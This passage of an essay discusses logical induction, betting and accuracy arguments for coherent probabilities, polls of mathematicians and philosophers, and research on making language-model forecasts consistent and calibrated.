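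Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that an inductor learns any analogy that shows up in the pattern of answers. If a polynomial-time program can write out two series of hard questions, and the nth questions in each usually have the same answer, the inductor's probabilities for the paired questions converge, except where it has learned to predict the differences. He added that if mathematicians have a mental procedure for making creative leaps, presumably an efficient program could use it to trade, and the inductor's probabilities would have to become at least as accurate as theirs. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies fit into matched series of statements. Yuan thought that how people use analogy was more a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper concerns how an ideal reasoner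 with limited computation ought to reason.

Euler's case supports Benson-Tilsen. The framework was missing, but people could already state the conclusion, a claim about a sum of fractions, and compare it with a numerical total. A trader with Euler's hunch could have bet on it and won. A trader with a new philosophical concept earns nothing from it in such a market unless it leads to correct predictions about claims in the old vocabulary that someone eventually settles.

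Revising a concept is harder to model than adding one. Galileo pointed out in 1638 that every whole number has a square, so there seem to be as many squares as numbers, although most numbers are not squares. He concluded that "equal" and "greater" do not apply to infinite collections. Under Cantor's definition of size, the two collections are equal. An inductor could use a spare symbol for Cantor's notion, add the definition to its list, and assign probabilities to claims about size in both senses. But Cantor's achievement was to persuade mathematicians that his notion was the one worth using, and adding the definition to a list does not establish that.

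A language rich enough for every future concept would also face the trade-off between richness and accessible probabilities. Mercier and colleagues report that Gaifman considered this an important and neglected problem.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing in response, in ways nobody can observe, so that one later proposes and evaluates differently. He thinks machine learning might manage the evaluation but is unlikely to capture the rest. Logical induction seems to have a similar gap. A logical inductor is also strongest at evaluation, since it proposes strategies by going through all of them in order.

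### Few questions, each unlike the others

The theorems that constrain an inductor's prices on particular days apply to long sequences of similar questions. Philosophers have a few hundred famous questions at most, and the question of whether numbers exist has little in common with the question of whether promises still bind people after circumstances change.

Mathematicians also form opinions about single questions, often by fitting them into a larger family. Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which is about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. According to Morgan, experts had no common view of it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, but experts came to believe both. Coherence explains why, because the broader conjecture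 implies the Poincaré conjecture. If the probability of the broader conjecture rises from 20% to 80%, that of the Poincaré conjecture must rise to at least 80%, even if it was 50% before. Grigori Perelman proved both conjectures in the early 2000s.

A philosopher can similarly argue that a moral theory is probably right about a disputed case because it gives the right verdict in many clear ones. But Thurston had proofs for his clear cases, while the philosopher has only the agreement of people who consider them clear, so the method is only as reliable as those people's judgments.

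Philosophical arguments provide a better supply of similar questions. Philosophers produce thousands of them, and logic often settles whether a precisely stated argument is valid. An inductor could learn which styles of argument tend to contain a mistake and lower its confidence in a new argument in one of those styles before anybody finds the flaw. This would help philosophers judge the steps of an argument, but not its premises.

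Questions that philosophers once asked and science has since answered might be another source of training, but they may differ from the questions that remain. One participant in the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* held that philosophers are good at cutting manageable pieces out of large questions for other sciences to answer, and bad at answering questions themselves. Another counted physics as a part of philosophy that people have understood well enough to separate from the rest. On both views, the answered questions do differ from the others, probably because they were easier to settle. Even if the simpler theory turned out to be right in 60% of the answered cases, no theorem about logical inductors implies that it is right in 60% of the others.

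### Prudence and truth

Avoiding exploitation is a way to protect one's money, which seems to be a different aim from believing what is true. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) similarly concludes that induction in general is "not a method for discovering truth, but for maintaining coherence in belief revision". It follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in treating induction as deductive logic extended to uncertain premises.

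Philosophers have tried to replace the betting argument with one about accuracy. James Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent probabilities are further from the truth than they need to be, whatever the truth is. Suppose someone gives 40% to "numbers exist" and 40% to its negation. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Her inaccuracy is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whichever claim is true. Giving each claim 50% would lower it to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in both cases.

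Pettigrew points out that this argument and the Dutch book argument have the same structure. In each, a person is at fault if some alternative would be better in every world under consideration, so the conclusion depends on which worlds those are. If only logically possible worlds count, a person who gives 10% to the true value of a digit of pi does worse in every world than one who is certain of it, and both arguments require omniscience. If worlds with other digits remain personally possible for her, neither argument rules out 10%. Pettigrew presents the Dutch book argument because it is one of the main reasons people accept omniscience as a requirement, but he does not endorse it.

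Judging probabilities by their accuracy answers much of the objection, since the demand that they fit together no longer depends on money. But it doesn't help anyone choose among coherent opinions. Someone who gives "numbers exist" 90% and its negation 10% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.02 if she is right and 1.62 if she is wrong, and no other opinion has a lower penalty in both cases.

Non-dogmatism does not follow from the accuracy argument. A person who gives "numbers exist" probability zero has a perfect accuracy score if there are no numbers, so no other probability is more accurate in every world. Raising hers to 1% would make her slightly less accurate if there are no numbers and slightly more accurate if there are. Only the betting argument rules out her certainty, and it does so by counting winnings that nobody will ever pay.

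## How people and language models fare on unsettled questions

The betting and accuracy arguments don't show whether someone with consistent opinions ends up near the truth, but two kinds of evidence bear on the question. Some people state opinions about a mathematical claim years before anyone settles it, and a later proof shows whether they were right. Researchers have also made the answers of language models (programs trained to predict text) more consistent without telling them the right answers, then checked whether the models became more accurate.

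### Opinions about P and NP

The best record of mathematical opinion concerns P versus NP, which is still an open question. It asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time) can also be solved quickly. *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), by the computer scientist William Gasarch, reported the views of 100 people he had reached through newsgroups and email. He repeated the poll twice, and his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares all three polls.

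| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that confidence that P ≠ NP has risen from 61% to 83% to 88% in Gasarch's polls. Most of that rise happened because respondents who took neither side disappeared from the results. In 2002, 22 people offered no opinion and four thought the question was independent of the axioms. For the 2019 poll, Gasarch switched to an online form with set answers, and he suspects that people felt obliged to pick one. Among those who took a side, the split has hardly changed.

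In 2019, 99% of the people Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. The first group's reasons are mostly about failed attempts. Richard Karp, who showed in 1972 how many practical problems depend on the question, told Gasarch in 2002 that his only supporting argument was that nobody had found a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in NP. Ronald Fagin said he had proved a closely related claim at least twice and its negation at least twice, though none of the proofs lasted more than about three days.

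Of the 79 people in the 2002 poll who predicted when the problem would be resolved, 17 chose a date before 2020 and were wrong.

Opinions on related questions have changed more. In 2012 all 13 people who answered thought that random numbers never give a computer an essential advantage in speed (P = BPP). In 2019 only 61 of 94 thought so, although 98% of the experts still did. Respondents in 2019 also split 52 to 56 on whether a computer can always tell quickly if two networks have the same structure. László Babai had found a method that comes close to polynomial time, and Gasarch points out that people could take this as a sign either that a truly fast method is near or that Babai had reached the limit.

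Gasarch also asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine hearing from three eminent theorists that someone had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of 89 people, 17 said they would then guess P = NP. This change of mind is reasonable because one clever algorithm could prove that P = NP, whereas nobody knows how to begin proving the opposite. Suppose someone is 95% sure that P ≠ NP, and thinks the chance of a resolution this decade is 1% if she is right and 20% if she is wrong. If she learns this decade only that the problem has been resolved, P ≠ NP has a weight of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and P = NP has a weight of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so she should give P = NP a probability of about 51%.

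The same effect would distort any comparison between opinions and later proofs, because easy claims get settled first, and how easy a claim is to settle may depend on whether it is true. There is also little data to compare. *Guess Which Way?* cites the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, as a result that people guessed correctly before it was proved, but nobody took a poll. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports that there is little data on opinion about problems other than P versus NP.

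### Patterns that stopped

Mathematicians have sometimes trusted a pattern that later failed. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated the number of primes up to x with the logarithmic integral, li(x), which adds up the chance 1/ln t that a number near t is prime. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The estimate was too high in every table anyone made, and many mathematicians came to believe it always would be. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that the prime count overtakes the estimate infinitely often. Nobody has found a specific number where this happens, but calculations point to a region near 1.4 × 10^316.

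The Mertens conjecture had similar support. Each whole number gets a score of 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. M(n) is the total of the scores up to n, so M(10) = −1. After checking up to 10,000, Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(n) always lies between −√n and √n. Later calculations seemed to support this by a wide margin, since M(n) stays within 0.6 × √n of zero from n = 200 to n = 10^14. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof did not produce a counterexample, and nobody has found one since.

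Checking many cases gives strong evidence for a general law only if a false law would probably have failed one of them. Suppose a mathematician gives a law an even chance of being true, then searches up to 10^14 and finds no counterexample. If a false law would have had a counterexample in that range with probability 99%, her confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 99%. If that probability is only 10%, her confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or 53%. When a law depends on quantities that grow extremely slowly, 10^14 is a small number for testing it.

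Specialists had reasons to doubt the Mertens conjecture long before it was disproved in 1985, even though the tables supported it. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, their total would repeatedly exceed √n. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that the conjecture would require unexplained arithmetical relations among the numbers that govern the distribution of primes.

The tables were still an excellent guide to individual cases. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994, assuming some standard conjectures, that the prime count exceeds li(x) for only about 0.00003% of numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The mistake was to infer the general law. A logical inductor does not become certain of an unproved law, which looks sensible here, although it would also stay uncertain about a true law that had not been proved.

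Mathematicians remember these two cases because they were surprising. The cases show that a long pattern can fail, but not how often, because nobody has counted the well-supported conjectures that turned out to be true.

### A model's forecasts of its own proofs

Language models have now settled enough open conjectures to have a record of their own. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) collects 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, all written in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. Models resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per attempt. The benchmark counts how many conjectures a model resolves and doesn't test how well it can guess beforehand whether they are true.

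In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities before the problems were attempted. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with calculus. It included only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability for each. The same model family then worked on them until September 1. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

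| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model scored 0.351, whereas saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% every time about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a complete proof.

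The stated probabilities ranked the problems much better than they predicted the success rate. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time. However, there were only nine successes, and some problems had similar proofs, so they were not fully independent tests. The experiment also covered only one model, and only problems to which it had given a high chance of success.

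These probabilities concern the model's chance of settling a conjecture, not the chance that the conjecture is true. A model could be 95% sure that a conjecture is true and 1% sure of proving it. If Khaitan and colleagues had also asked for probabilities of truth, they could have scored only 12 of the 87 by September 1, because the other 75 were still open. The model had solved nine of those 12, and other people's work had settled three.

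### Two surveys of philosophers

Philosophers' opinions are better recorded than mathematicians', but there are no proofs to compare them with. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments on 30 questions (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The 2020 survey covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world and 100 questions. Participants first received the original 30 questions and 20 new ones, and could then choose to answer 50 more (Daily Nous, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins*, 2020).

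One of the original questions asks whether abstract objects such as numbers exist. In 2009 about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that they do, and about 38% the view that they do not. In 2020 the figures were about 38% and 42%. Support for the view that free will is compatible with a world governed by strict causes stayed at about 59%. Support for atheism fell from about 73% to 67%.

None of these changes looks like convergence, and some may not be changes of mind, because Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey reached a wider range of philosophers than their 2009 survey. The 2020 survey therefore also collected information on how views had changed since 2009. Differences between Gasarch's polls may also reflect who responded.

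Bourget and Chalmers can't tell from their 2020 survey which views are correct, but disagreement among philosophers limits how accurate they can be as a group. If the question about numbers has an answer, more than a third of the philosophers surveyed were wrong about it, whichever answer is right. When everybody agrees on a question, they could all be right or all be wrong.

Philosophers have also made some predictions that were checked. In 2009, PhilPapers ran a second survey asking people to guess the results of its first. The 727 respondents included 438 professional philosophers and people with doctorates. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) concluded that many philosophers are substantially mistaken about their colleagues' views. This matters for payout rules that reward agreement, because people can't deliberately match an opinion they misjudge.

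### Measuring incoherence as arbitrage

Researchers can question a language model thousands of times, so they can measure how well its opinions fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted a way to judge forecasts before the events happen. They measured incoherence as the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the model at its own probabilities. For a claim priced at p and its negation priced at q, the guaranteed profit is

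−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ) dollars.

Prices of 50% and 60% give about 1 cent, and prices of 60% and 60% give about 4 cents. Any pair that adds up to 100% gives nothing.

Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules, including that a claim cannot be more likely than something it implies. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, among the best reasoning models at the time, violated the rule about negations by at least a cent in more than half the cases.

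More consistent models were generally also more accurate. The correlation between total arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. It varied widely by rule. For one rule about conditional probabilities it was 0.92 and 0.71, respectively, while for negation it was 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both consistency and accuracy.

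They then tested whether making forecasts consistent improves them. Their program asked a model several related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a bookmaker would bet on. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule being applied, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. A model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy seven of the ten rules perfectly.

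Joyce showed that making the probabilities of a claim and its negation consistent can lower their total error whichever of the two is true, but the more accurate forecast can still get worse. If a model gives 60% to a true claim and 60% to its negation, changing both to 50% makes the forecast for the negation more accurate and the forecast for the claim less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simple corrections can "steal" strength from one forecast to improve another. It recommends looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast as well as its probability.

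Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced the separate rules with a single test. They divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. They then used a standard optimization method to find the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the two combined 81.67%. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

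Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy were closely correlated (0.91). But accuracy varied little despite the hundredfold difference in coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the question could raise incoherence tenfold, so a model with a low profit under one wording may have a much higher one under another. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

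Their method needs no answers, so it would work just as well on questions about numbers or free will. The link between consistency and accuracy may not hold for such questions, because they, like Paleka and colleagues, could establish it only on questions that were later resolved. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency today predicts accuracy over a longer period.

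### Training on consistency

Several researchers want to train models for consistency directly. *Position* (2026) argues that this can often be done without any outside source of correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for this claim in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where they trained models on labels the models had produced themselves.

They started from models that had only learned to predict text and gave them statements to label true or false. A search program looked for the set of labels with the highest score on

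α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can guess each label from all the others. The search began with a few random labels, usually eight, then added or changed one at a time and repaired any contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the two parts of the score with two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on a test of computer code or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability favours two of them, the set in which honesty and correct code are more harmless and the set in which lying and cheating are. The first is more likely than the second only because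 of what the model has already learned about harmlessness.

Models trained on their own labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct labels. They judged solutions to school mathematics problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the accuracies were 90.9% and 92.0%. When guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, models trained on their own labels were right about 80% of the time, and people were right 60% of the time.

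An older method, which searches inside a model for a pattern that gives opposite answers to contradictory statements, reached only 67% on the mathematics problems and 63% on the misconceptions. It also doesn't identify which end of the pattern means "true", so Wen and colleagues reported whichever direction scored better. The ambiguity arises because swapping true and false throughout preserves every contradiction between a statement and its negation, just as swapping atoms with their negations turned one logical inductor into another.

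The model's earlier training seems to make the difference, because it had learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had checked sums, looked things up and corrected each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore describes the whole process as semi-supervised, since the pretrained model it starts from determines which sets of labels count as coherent. Wen and colleagues showed the limit of this by testing the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The models had no way to know about the preference, so the method did no better than guessing.

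### Consistent mistakes

Consistency can also make mistakes harder to notice. A common way to check a model is to ask it the same question several times and trust the most frequent answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, so someone who relied on agreement would be more likely to accept a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that agreement predicted correctness in all twelve tests, but only weakly, with no correlation above 0.6.

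Training on consistency can fail in the same way if the labels are consistent but track something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to provoke this failure. In one, each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, statements by politicians and others could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by political leaning, even when prompted to judge accuracy. Combining several methods, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only sometimes.

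Another of Canavan and colleagues' datasets mixes mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answers. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores in the middle. Every method they tested did significantly worse on their datasets than on ordinary ones. Even passing this test would show only that a method was unsure about the political claims, not whether it leaned the right way, because there is no answer key.
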